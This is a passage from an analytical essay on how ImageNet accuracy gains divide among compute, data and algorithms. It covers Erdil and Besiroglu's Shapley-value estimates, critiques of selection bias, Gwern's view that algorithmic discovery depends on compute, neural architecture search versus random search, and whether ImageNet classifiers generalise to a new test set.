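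The retraining studies also start with networks too recent to settle the argument about 2012. Wightman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *Revisiting ResNets* all used a ResNet as the old network, and none of them retrained AlexNet with a modern recipe. AlexNet might not gain much from one. The recipe that added 4.3 points to ResNet-50 added only 1.7 to ResNet-18, which suggests that a network needs a certain capacity before better training can help it much. Pre-training AlexNet, or a much wider version of it, on billions of pictures with a recipe tuned for it would directly test whether any architecture would suffice.

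## Dividing the credit among compute, data and algorithms

Retraining experiments compare a few networks at a time. A statistical model can use the published scores of a whole field, but it needs stronger assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted such a model to ImageNet results and attributed about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The equal shares for compute and algorithms would favor neither side in the dispute over brute force, but whether to accept them depends on how the model works and what counts as an algorithm.

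### A formula for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu assembled data on 124 networks by extending an earlier dataset. They used each network's top-1 accuracy, training compute, number of training pictures and year, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(β₁ + β_Y × Y + β_D × ln D) × σ(α₁ + α_Y × Y + α_C × ln C)

Y is the number of years since 2012, D the number of training pictures and C the training compute. Fitting sets the α and β constants to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

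The formula multiplies a compute factor by a data factor, both below 1, so accuracy can't exceed either one. Even unlimited compute can't raise a network's accuracy above the data factor when it has too few pictures, and the compute factor sets the same kind of limit when pictures are unlimited but compute is scarce.

The formula doesn't include a network's architecture or training recipe directly, so it uses the year as a proxy for both. If networks from 2018 score higher than networks from 2014 with the same compute and the same pictures, the fit attributes the difference to the year, and Erdil and Besiroglu call this difference algorithmic progress.

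The constants matter mostly through two ratios. The compute factor can be rewritten using

α_Y × Y + α_C × ln C = α_C × ln(C × e^(rY)), where r = α_Y / α_C

so a year of better algorithms has the same effect on this factor as multiplying compute by e^r. The fitted r is about 1.01, which makes each year worth a multiplication by about 2.7. The matching ratio for data is about 0.38, so each year also counts as having 1.5 times as many pictures.

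### Splitting a gain between two causes

When compute and algorithms both improve, the share of the accuracy gain credited to each depends on the order in which they are added. Updating the algorithms first and then adding compute gives a different split from doing the reverse. Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. They credit each factor with its average gain over every possible order of adding the factors, which means six orders for three factors.

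The calculation is easier to follow when the changes can be made in only two orders. For AlexNet, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 61%. If the date moves three years later and the compute is multiplied by 20, with the number of pictures unchanged, the prediction rises 13 points to about 74%.

In the compute factor, three years count as

e^(3 × 1.01) ≈ 21

times as much compute. Better algorithms and the real 20-fold increase therefore raise this factor by almost the same amount. Whichever comes first gets more credit, because the curve is already flattening: the two factors multiply to 0.61, so each must be at least 0.61, and the logistic curve gets steadily less steep above 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives algorithms about 6.9 of the 13 points, or 53%, and compute about 6.1, or 47%. Algorithms come out slightly ahead mainly because the year also raises the data factor.

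AlexNet and ResNet-152 were about this far apart in time and compute, but ResNet-152 scored 77.8% on single crops, nearly four points above the prediction.

### The published shares

Erdil and Besiroglu did the same calculation for pairs of well-known networks. BiT-L is a very large ResNet, and ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are large vision transformers.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
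| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points changes most of these shares by only a point or two. Almost all of the algorithms' credit comes from using compute better. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, for example, algorithms account for 65% of the gain, with about 60 points from using compute better and about 5 from using data better.

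The algorithmic share in the first row can be roughly reproduced from the models' dates and training compute alone. The formula doesn't account for ResNet-50's shortcuts, so the share doesn't measure what ResNet's design achieved. ResNet-50 used about seven times AlexNet's training compute, which adds ln 7 ≈ 1.95 to the logarithm of effective compute. Three years of algorithmic progress add 3.03, so algorithms account for 3.03 / (3.03 + 1.95) ≈ 61% of the increase, close to the published 65%.

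The formula would give the same split to any other network from 2015 with the same compute and pictures. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compares two 34-layer networks, one plain and one with shortcuts. The formula treats them as identical, though their accuracies differed by 3.5 points. The shares describe the average network of a given year, so they can't be used to credit a particular invention.

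The algorithms' share falls from 65% or more for the early pairs to between 25% and 35% for the later ones because compute and data grew faster between the later pairs. The fall isn't evidence that researchers were running out of ideas, since the formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate and so couldn't show a slowdown. Erdil and Besiroglu say they chose a constant rate because they had too few networks, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the real pace was constant.

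### How quickly the required compute fell

The same fit, with r = 1.01, implies that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every ln 2 / 1.01 ≈ 0.69 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline figure is nine months, the average over many fits to resampled data, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Nine months is shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found by retraining networks, though 16 lies within the interval.

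The worked example gives a roughly equal split, but the interval is wide enough that either algorithms or compute could account for most of the gain. Three years of algorithmic progress are equivalent to a 2.7-fold increase in compute if the compute requirement halves every 25 months, and a 512-fold increase if it halves every four months. With the same 20-fold increase in actual compute, dividing the credit in proportion to the logarithms, as a rough guide, would give algorithms between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain.

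Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula instead of picking a target accuracy, as Hernandez and Brown had done, because the answer depends on the target. They illustrate this by estimating the halving time separately for several targets:

| Target accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The last figure would mean that the compute needed for 88% accuracy fell about 250,000-fold in a year, which is not believable. Few networks had reached 88%, and all of them were recent, so one network that used far less compute than a slightly earlier one could probably produce such a number. The estimates vary much less for accuracies from 60% to 84%.

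The table also shows that Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time at 60% accuracy, which is about AlexNet's level, is 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. This weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that the earlier estimate was slower partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Published scores and retrained copies must differ in some other way.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that the fitted formula in effect averages over the possible targets. The essay adds that the extra compute old methods need to match new ones may differ from the compute new methods save when matching old ones. The formula can't allow for this difference because it multiplies effective compute by 2.7 each year at every scale.

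In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) had taken a simpler approach, plotting error on ImageNet against the arithmetic in a single pass through each network. Error was proportional to compute to the power −0.11, so halving the error would take roughly 500 times as much arithmetic. Compute explained 43% of the variance in performance. A time trend, added to represent better algorithms, explained another 12%, and three years of that trend improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given error halves about every 11 months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine. Because Erdil and Besiroglu extended the same data, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be.

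The 43% and 12% are shares of the variance among networks that the formula explains, not shares of progress, and nearly half of the variance remains unexplained. They also depend on the order in which the variables enter the formula, a problem that Shapley values are meant to solve. Thompson and colleagues entered compute first and time second. Because both rose over the decade, time would very likely have explained more than 12% if they had entered it first.

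### What the calendar year includes

Economists have a similar problem when they measure technology. They estimate how much growth extra labour and capital explain and attribute the rest, called the Solow residual, to technical progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of algorithmic progress to this residual. A residual includes everything the other terms leave out, which for ImageNet means many factors.

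The formula includes the number of pictures but not how useful they are, so a fit like this one would count the 2.4 points that Siméoni and colleagues gained by choosing their pictures more carefully as a gain from algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu also count some gains from faster GPU software as algorithmic progress. Where a paper didn't give enough detail to count operations, they estimated compute from the training time and the chips' top speed, often assuming that the chips achieved 30% of it. If a better code library lets the same chips do more useful work per hour, training takes less time, and the network appears to have reached its accuracy with less compute. They regard this as an advantage of their method because it captures improvements that retraining misses, but it is less helpful for measuring what architectures contributed.

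Some of the residual may not be progress. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a co-author says that part of the gain on ImageNet is "overlearning", in which researchers adapt their methods to the test in ways that don't help elsewhere. The evidence is that training networks to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures lowers their ImageNet score but makes them better at other tasks after further training. The co-author calls ImageNet a bad benchmark and says the paper used it because nobody had tested the older networks on better ones.

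Wrong labels also distort the fit, because the formula assumes that unlimited compute and data would bring accuracy to 100%. The same author guessed that 1% or 2% of the labels were wrong and didn't think this mattered much below that level. Volkov and colleagues later put the figure at about 12%.

The data term is the least certain part. More than half of the 124 networks trained on the same 1.28 million pictures, and most of the others pre-trained on a different collection before adapting to ImageNet, which isn't equivalent to training on more ImageNet pictures. Adding a term for the difference between collections did not improve the fit. The fit estimates that algorithms increase the effective amount of data by 38% a year, but the interval runs from −47% to 134%, so it can't establish that the effect is positive.

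The analysis omits architecture search, so the compute share excludes the compute used to find designs such as EfficientNet's.

### Why year and compute are hard to pull apart

If every team had trained with exactly twice as much compute each year, no statistical method could separate the effect of the year from the effect of the compute. The fit depends on the few networks that depart from the trend, such as a small network from a late year or a large one from an early year. One reason these are rare, according to a LessWrong post, is that methods developed for large networks often do worse than older ones when scaled down, so hardly anyone publishes the scaled-down version.

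With so little data, very different sets of constants fit almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of Erdil and Besiroglu's resampled fits, the procedure converged on a solution far from the usual one. They therefore call the ordinary standard errors for the constants unreliable and also report intervals from the resampling.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They credit scaling with 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms with the rest. They acknowledge the same difficulty in separating the two contributions, because better algorithms and larger scale tended to arrive together. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that growing compute, rather than a steady supply of inventions, may explain most of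 the measured algorithmic progress in language.

### Whitfill's criticism

Ho and colleagues, like Erdil and Besiroglu, assume that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so that every team has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result in either direction.

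The argument is easiest to state for data alone. Let L be a model's error, D the amount of training data and Y the year. Ho and colleagues' formula then reduces to

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_Y × Y

and the rate of progress is β_Y / β, the yearly improvement expressed as an equivalent increase in data. Whitfill adds a term, −β × ε, where ε measures how much better a team's methods are than the average for that year. The fit can't observe ε. If teams choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are, ε and D will be related, and the fit will blame or credit D for the effects of ε.

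If two teams reach the same error in the same year, but one has much better methods and needs only a tenth of the data, the extra data used by the other team appears to have had no effect. The fitted β is then too small, and dividing the yearly improvement by it makes each year of progress look equivalent to an enormous increase in data. If the team with the better methods also used more data, the fit would understate progress instead.

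Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Whitfill cautions that these numbers depend on how much the teams' methods are assumed to vary.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the data give a β of around 0.37, while their fit gives about 0.04. If selection bias accounts for the whole difference, they overstated the rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to the size of the models in their collection. Still, Anson Ho, the paper's lead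 author, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 that the point was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks language models are progressing quickly, because several different methods suggest it, but no longer trusts the specific numbers.

Whitfill says the lesson applies to almost all estimates of this kind, which would include the one for images. The factor of nine comes from language models, so it can't be assumed to hold for images. For ImageNet, even the direction of the error is unclear. MobileNet and ShuffleNet used unusually efficient methods and were designed to use little compute, which would lead a fit to overstate progress. Google's largest networks combined very good methods with very large amounts of compute, which would have the opposite effect.

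No newer estimate for images seems to have replaced Erdil and Besiroglu's. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses their figure, stated as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. This is a factor of 2.5 a year, which halves the compute needed every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organisation's work on the subject, includes no new estimate for vision in its entries from August 2025 to September 2026.

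### Shares and what would have happened otherwise

Even if the fit were perfect and the split really were 50–50, progress without the extra compute would not necessarily have been half as large. Suppose a box needs two keys to open. Shapley values give each key half the credit, but they would do the same if either key alone could open the box. Taking away one key leaves the box shut in the first case and makes no difference in the second.

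Any estimate of what would have happened depends on how far compute and algorithms can replace each other, and the formula assumes the answer. Within its compute factor, more compute can make up for any shortfall in algorithms. The LessWrong author says this assumption is "not based on anything we infer from the data", and expects the two to depend on each other more when one is far ahead of the other. Formulas with quite different assumptions give nearly the same predictions for networks with an ordinary balance of compute and algorithms, so the data can't show which formula is right. The author therefore advises against using the model to predict how an unusual combination would perform.

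An old design trained with a huge amount of compute is such a combination. In the worked example, better algorithms were worth a 21-fold increase in compute, on top of the actual 20-fold increase. Taken literally, the formula implies that the methods of 2012 could have reached 74% with somewhat more than 400 times AlexNet's compute and no extra images. That would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a large company could easily have afforded a few years later. The plain networks tested by He and colleagues give good reason to doubt this implication, at least if the extra compute goes into more layers.

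A commenter in the same discussion objects that such comparisons help with forecasting but "are not causal models of research", since researchers also need compute to run the experiments that produce new algorithms. Writing about language models, Epoch AI makes the narrower point that only an experiment, not past results, can show how GPT-4 would have done with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

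Researchers have run this kind of experiment on SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which solvers from 2019 ran on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s ran on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems. For ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown's measurements correspond to running newer algorithms on older hardware, but not to running older algorithms on newer hardware.

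## Trial and error as a use of computing power

Shares like Erdil and Besiroglu's count only the computation used to train each published network. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer on AI who objected that such figures don't explain how research works, thinks they miss the main source of better algorithms. According to this discovery version of the compute-alone thesis, researchers found the later designs by testing a great many, and cheap computation made the tests possible.

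### Many small runs or a few large ones

The exchange began with a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* about proposals to pause the largest AI training runs. The commenter argued that a pause would barely slow algorithmic progress, because researchers develop algorithms in many small runs, and that even a permanent cap on run size would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI.

Gwern answered that algorithmic progress is just "'compute' in a trenchcoat". On this view, researchers have plenty of ideas, often old ones, but are short of the computing power needed to find out which ones work. Gwern says that networks with shortcut connections existed by 1989, when nobody could make any use of them. The compute in a published training run would therefore be only a lower bound on the compute needed to get the result, and if the supply of compute stopped growing, researchers would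 stop finding better algorithms.

The first commenter replied that nobody had denied the need for experiments. During a pause on large runs, researchers could still do small ones, on chips that would keep getting cheaper. People who make transformers more efficient mostly run small experiments and extrapolate, so they know fairly well how a big run will turn out before they start it. Another participant partly agreed, but said that some techniques seem to work much better above a certain size, so small results have to be checked at large scale. The largest runs also grow so fast that an experiment can be small by comparison and still use a tremendous amount of compute.

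These positions conflict less than they appear to, since Gwern's claim is about the total amount of compute and the reply is about the size of each run. Image recognition has examples that support both. The 110-layer ResNet that Kaiming He's team trained on CIFAR-10 had only 1.7 million weights, but it was enough to show that shortcuts let very deep networks train well. Shortcuts hardly help shallow networks, though, so a researcher without enough compute to train deeper ones would have had no reason to keep the shortcuts.

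The results from language models suggest that small runs can greatly understate an idea's value. An earlier estimate put the algorithmic gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than 100-fold at small scales, even after adding innovations from other papers to the ones they tested. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of that work, the tested innovations that help equally at every scale make up less than a tenth of the total improvement extrapolated to 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such findings as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would fail.

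DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, is harder to credit to either algorithms or computing power. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its final training run at 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3's designers made up for scarce hardware with better algorithms, as the first commenter would expect. But the innovations that helped them most work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU hours is still a substantial amount of computing.

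### How people found the early designs

Nobody seems to have counted the networks that researchers trained and discarded before 2015, but it is possible to estimate an upper limit for AlexNet. According to the Computer History Museum, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on one computer. A full run took five or six days, so he had time for 61 to 73 runs in a year. That work can't have used much more than 70 times the compute needed to train the published network, and it probably used less. The estimate leaves out everything that other people had already tried, including the experiments behind convolution, dropout and the rectified linear unit.

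The rectified unit is a good example of blind testing. Its formula, max(0, x), is so simple that anyone could have tried it in the 1980s. One argument is that researchers preferred smooth functions such as tanh because backpropagation needs slopes and the rectified unit has no definite slope at zero. They switched because the rectified unit did better in tests, and even afterwards they found it a bit hard to explain why. This is what one would expect if faster hardware let people try things they had theoretical reasons to avoid.

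The argument is weaker than it looks, because Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did have an explanation for the advantage of rectified units. Researchers could also have tested these units in 1989, since LeCun's network took only three days to train. They would probably have dropped them, because rectified units brought no substantial gain in Karpathy's copy of that network. Better hardware seems to have helped more by allowing a test on a network big enough to benefit than by allowing more tests.

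Before designing residual connections, Kaiming He and his colleagues worked out that training was failing to find a solution their deeper plain network could represent. They then designed the connections to make that solution easy to reach. Neither step required a long list of candidate designs.

Computing power still mattered, because nobody could have seen the failure without training a 34-layer network on ImageNet. The team also used trial and error in 2016, when it compared altered shortcuts with the plain version. Batch normalization likewise began with a diagnosis. GoogLeNet is a more doubtful case, since its designers weren't sure that their guiding principles explained its success.

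### Letting a program run the trials

Architecture search uses a program to choose network designs, so it tests the discovery thesis more directly than any historical account can. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller describes an image network one layer at a time, choosing the height, width and number of each layer's filters and which earlier layers feed into it. The system then trains that network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and tests it on 5,000 pictures not used in training. The controller's reward is the cube of the resulting accuracy.

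After each batch of m designs, the system adjusts the controller's weights in the direction

(1/m) × Σₖ (Rₖ − b) × ∇ log P(design k)

Here Rₖ is the reward for design k, P is the probability the controller gave that design, ∇ is the slope with respect to the controller's weights, and b is a running average of past rewards. If the average is 0.80, a design that earns 0.83 becomes more likely and one that earns 0.78 becomes less likely. Over thousands of designs, the controller shifts towards choices that have earned higher rewards.

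Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs. These were a tiny fraction of the possible designs. With four heights, four widths and four numbers of filters to choose from, each layer has 64 possible settings, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible combinations, before counting the connections between layers. One design had an error of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le reduced to 3.65%, their best result, by widening its layers. The best networks designed by people were about as good. Two versions of DenseNet, a relative of ResNet, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%.

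The next search produced better designs with less hardware. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues used the controller to design a small building block, called a cell, instead of a whole network. They searched on CIFAR-10's small pictures, then stacked more copies of the best cell to make NASNet, a network for ImageNet. NASNet scored 82.7%, 1.2 points above the best published human-designed network. SENet, a human-designed network not yet formally published, also scored 82.7%, but NASNet needed 56% as much arithmetic.

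Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a simpler procedure that imitates evolution. The program starts with 100 random cells and trains a small network from each. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Pick 25 networks at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy its design and make one random change, either to a connection or to an operation.
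3. Train the new network for 25 epochs and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest network, however good it is.

The last step guards against mediocre designs that score well by luck in one training run. Under the usual rule, which removes the worst network, such a design could stay and produce offspring for the whole experiment. When every network is removed after a short time, a design survives only if its descendants keep training well. Real and colleagues describe the method as "random search plus selection".

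| Search | Networks trained | Hardware | GPU-days | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 | – |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 2,000 | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 20,000 | 450 GPUs for 7 days | 3,150 | 82.8% |

The NASNet team used faster GPUs than the other two, so its advantage in GPU-days is partly due to hardware. Real and colleagues enlarged AmoebaNet-A, the evolved network, until they ran out of memory. The larger version reached 83.9% and needed 4.5 times as much arithmetic per picture. These searches show that a program with enough computation can find designs at least as good as the best made by hand, which is one point in favour of the discovery thesis.

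### How well random choice does

If selecting good designs was the hard part, then picking designs at random should do much worse. In the NASNet experiments, the best randomly chosen cell was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the controller's best cell, by more than one percentage point. Real and colleagues ran each method five times on the same hardware and also found that random choice performed worst. But Zoph and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small, and took this as a sign that they had defined the range of possible cells well.

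In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) suspected that random search had never been tested fairly. One well-known paper had compared its method with a single random design, and another had used only 24. Li and Talwalkar tested many more designs by using early stopping and weight sharing. Early stopping abandons unpromising networks after a little training, which let them evaluate more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. Weight sharing trains a single large network that contains every candidate. Each training step uses only the part of the network that belongs to one randomly chosen candidate. Afterwards, the program can score thousands of candidates without training any of them separately.

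| Method | Average CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B, evolution | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| NASNet-A, controller | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, which adjusts the design by its slope | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |

On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, random search with weight sharing misclassified about 20 more than NASNet-A and 30 more than AmoebaNet-B, but used less than a hundredth of the GPU time. The comparison isn't exact, because those two chose from different sets of possible cells. DARTS used the same set as the random searches, and its lead of 0.07 percentage points is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

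Random search results also varied more than the table suggests. Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing search five more times and got an average of 2.92% over all six runs. They could not check most rival methods in the same way. None of 12 recent papers on architecture search at leading conferences came with everything needed to reproduce the result exactly.

Training recipes also affect these scores. The small NASNet-A had an error of 3.41%, which Zoph and colleagues lowered to 2.65% by adding cutout, a technique that blanks out a random square of each training picture. That improvement was nearly four times the gap between NASNet-A and random search.

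### Networks with random wiring

Li and Talwalkar chose at random among cells that other people had defined. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov, Kaiming He and colleagues, 2019) went further and left the whole pattern of connections to chance. It used three standard methods from mathematics for generating random networks of points. The most successful method places 32 points in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbours, and then redirects some of the links to random points.

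Every point becomes a small processing step. It adds up its inputs with learned weights, applies a rectified linear unit, a 3 × 3 separable convolution and batch normalization, and sends the result along all its outgoing links. An extra link adds almost no arithmetic, so differently wired networks need the same amount of it to within about 2%. Differences in their accuracy therefore come from the wiring.

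Xie and colleagues trained five networks from each generator and averaged their scores instead of reporting the best.

| Multiply-and-add steps | Random wiring | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.58 billion | 74.7% | MobileNetV2 74.7%, NASNet-A 74.0%, AmoebaNet-C 75.7% |
| About 4 billion | 79.0% | ResNet-50 77.1%, ResNeXt-50 78.4% |
| About 8 billion | 80.1% | ResNet-101 78.8%, ResNeXt-101 79.5% |

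Some of the random networks' lead over ResNet came from differences other than wiring. They used separable convolutions, which do more with the same arithmetic, and the two larger sizes also had extra protection against overfitting, including the removal of a random link at each training step. The random networks scored 0.7 to 1.3 points lower than the largest networks from automated search, but they used about two-thirds as much arithmetic and trained for less than half as many epochs.

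Networks whose wiring was drawn by the same random generator typically differed in accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, only slightly more than a single ResNet-50 varies when trained repeatedly. The choice of generator mattered several times more, with average accuracy ranging from 70.7% for the worst to 73.8% for the best.

### What people had already chosen

The success of random choice makes sense given how much the designers had already decided. Zoph and Le's controller could use only convolutional layers with rectified units and batch normalization, all of which people had already found to work. Its first version couldn't connect distant layers, and later versions could do so only because Zoph and Le added the option, citing GoogLeNet and ResNet. The controller chose these connections well. Removing all of them from one of its networks raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%, and connecting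 every layer to every other raised it slightly, to 5.56%.

The NASNet search left even fewer design choices open. Zoph and colleagues describe the overall layout as "manually predetermined". They chose 13 possible operations that were common in published networks, and set the number of stacked cells and filters by hand. Each cell takes its input from the two cells before it and combines five pairs of signals. They also ran small preliminary experiments to decide what the search should include.

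That still leaves a lot of possible cells. At successive steps, the controller chooses each of its two inputs from 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 6 signals, applies one of 13 operations to each, and combines them in one of two ways. The number of possible sequences of choices for one cell is

(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 13¹⁰ × 2⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸

Some of the possible designs describe the same cell. A search that tries 20,000 designs covers almost none of them, and random search covers no more, so both can succeed only if good cells are common. They are common because people had filled the list of available parts with ones that work.

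Researchers also resumed the design work themselves after the programs had finished. Real and colleagues made AmoebaNet-D by extending the evolutionary trend by hand and tuning the result for speed, and it won the DAWNBench contest for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet. Tan and Le added a rule for enlarging the small network their search had found.

Xie and colleagues apply the same criticism to their own work. Their random networks are still divided into stages that shrink the picture and double the number of channels, as ResNet's are, and they tuned the generators' settings by trial and error. They conclude that human effort has moved from designing networks to designing the process that generates them. Brooks had made a very similar point about deep learning as a whole.

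This result is a problem for the discovery thesis. If a few random draws from a well-chosen family of networks are nearly as good as the best network from a search of 20,000, then most of the accuracy comes from the choice of family, and the big searches added only a fraction of a point. Gwern could answer that people learned which families are good through years of experiments. That is true of separable convolutions and batch normalization, which researchers kept using because they kept doing well in tests, but we can't tell from the published searches how much computation those earlier experiments took.

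### What a search costs beside one training run

OpenAI's estimate for Zoph and Le's search was about 4,000 times AlexNet's training compute. A fairer comparison is with the final network that a search produces. Real and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks for 25 epochs each, or 500,000 epochs in total. They trained their finished CIFAR-10 networks for 600 epochs, with twice as many cells per stack and a third more filters, which makes each epoch about 3.5 times as expensive:

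search ÷ final run ≈ 500,000 / (600 × 3.5) ≈ 240

By this rough count, the trials took 240 times as much computation as the final run reported in the results. The final run used less than 1% of the total, so its compute is only a lower bound, as Gwern points out. The ratio would be much smaller for the version trained on ImageNet, which has far more pictures and larger ones.

The ratio later fell. Li and Talwalkar say that searches with weight sharing need about as much computation as fully training one network. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) describes a search that took less than four hours on a single GPU and found a network with a 2.82% error on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le's search three years earlier took 22,400 GPU-days, more than 130,000 times as long, though the newer GPU was also considerably faster.

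The fall in search compute is itself a case of algorithmic progress replacing compute, this time in the search for algorithms. But the four-hour search looked for cells of the kind that the NASNet team had defined after a search that used far more compute. It built on that earlier work, so it doesn't show that good designs could always have been found with little compute. Once a team has published a good cell, anyone can use it without repeating the search. If thousands of people go on to train the result, a search that used as much compute as 240 training runs is a small part of the total.

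### Whether the gains were real

If thousands of teams spend years trying methods and keeping whatever scores best on the same 50,000 validation images, some of the methods they keep will just happen to suit those images. More compute would then allow more trials and raise scores without improving recognition of photographs in general.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photos from Flickr uploaded in a similar period and paying Mechanical Turk workers to check them. They then ran more than 60 existing models on both sets.

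| Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-A, large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet, also from automated search | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 points, yet their order hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both lists, and networks from automated search stayed at the top. A straight line describes the relationship well:

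new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Later designs lost less accuracy on the new pictures than earlier ones did. The slope was 1.11, meaning that each point gained on the original set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new set. Later designs had benefited from more rounds of testing on the old pictures, so they should have lost more if their gains had come from adapting to those pictures. Later designs also lost less on CIFAR-10, where the slope was about 1.7, although far more researchers were able to experiment on its small pictures.

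Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop. Luck in drawing the new pictures could account for only a point or two in a set of 10,000. The slope makes adaptation to the old test set an unlikely cause. They think most of the drop occurred because the new pictures were harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models' scores were almost exactly the same as on the old set.

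The progress looks somewhat smaller on the new pictures when measured in errors. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the error rate fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the original set, a reduction of 61%. On the new set it fell from 56.0% to 27.8%, still a reduction of 50%. AmoebaNet is further evidence that the gains were real, because its cells came from a search on CIFAR-10 and so could not have adapted to ImageNet's test pictures.

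The new test can't detect every kind of adaptation. Its pictures came from the same website as ImageNet's and went through the same kind of labelling, so a method that suits ImageNet's style of photograph, or its annotators' habits, would do well on both sets. The "overlearning" that a co-author of Erdil and Besiroglu's study described could be this kind of adaptation. Trial and error on ImageNet did produce networks that recognise new photographs better, at least when the photographs resemble ImageNet's.
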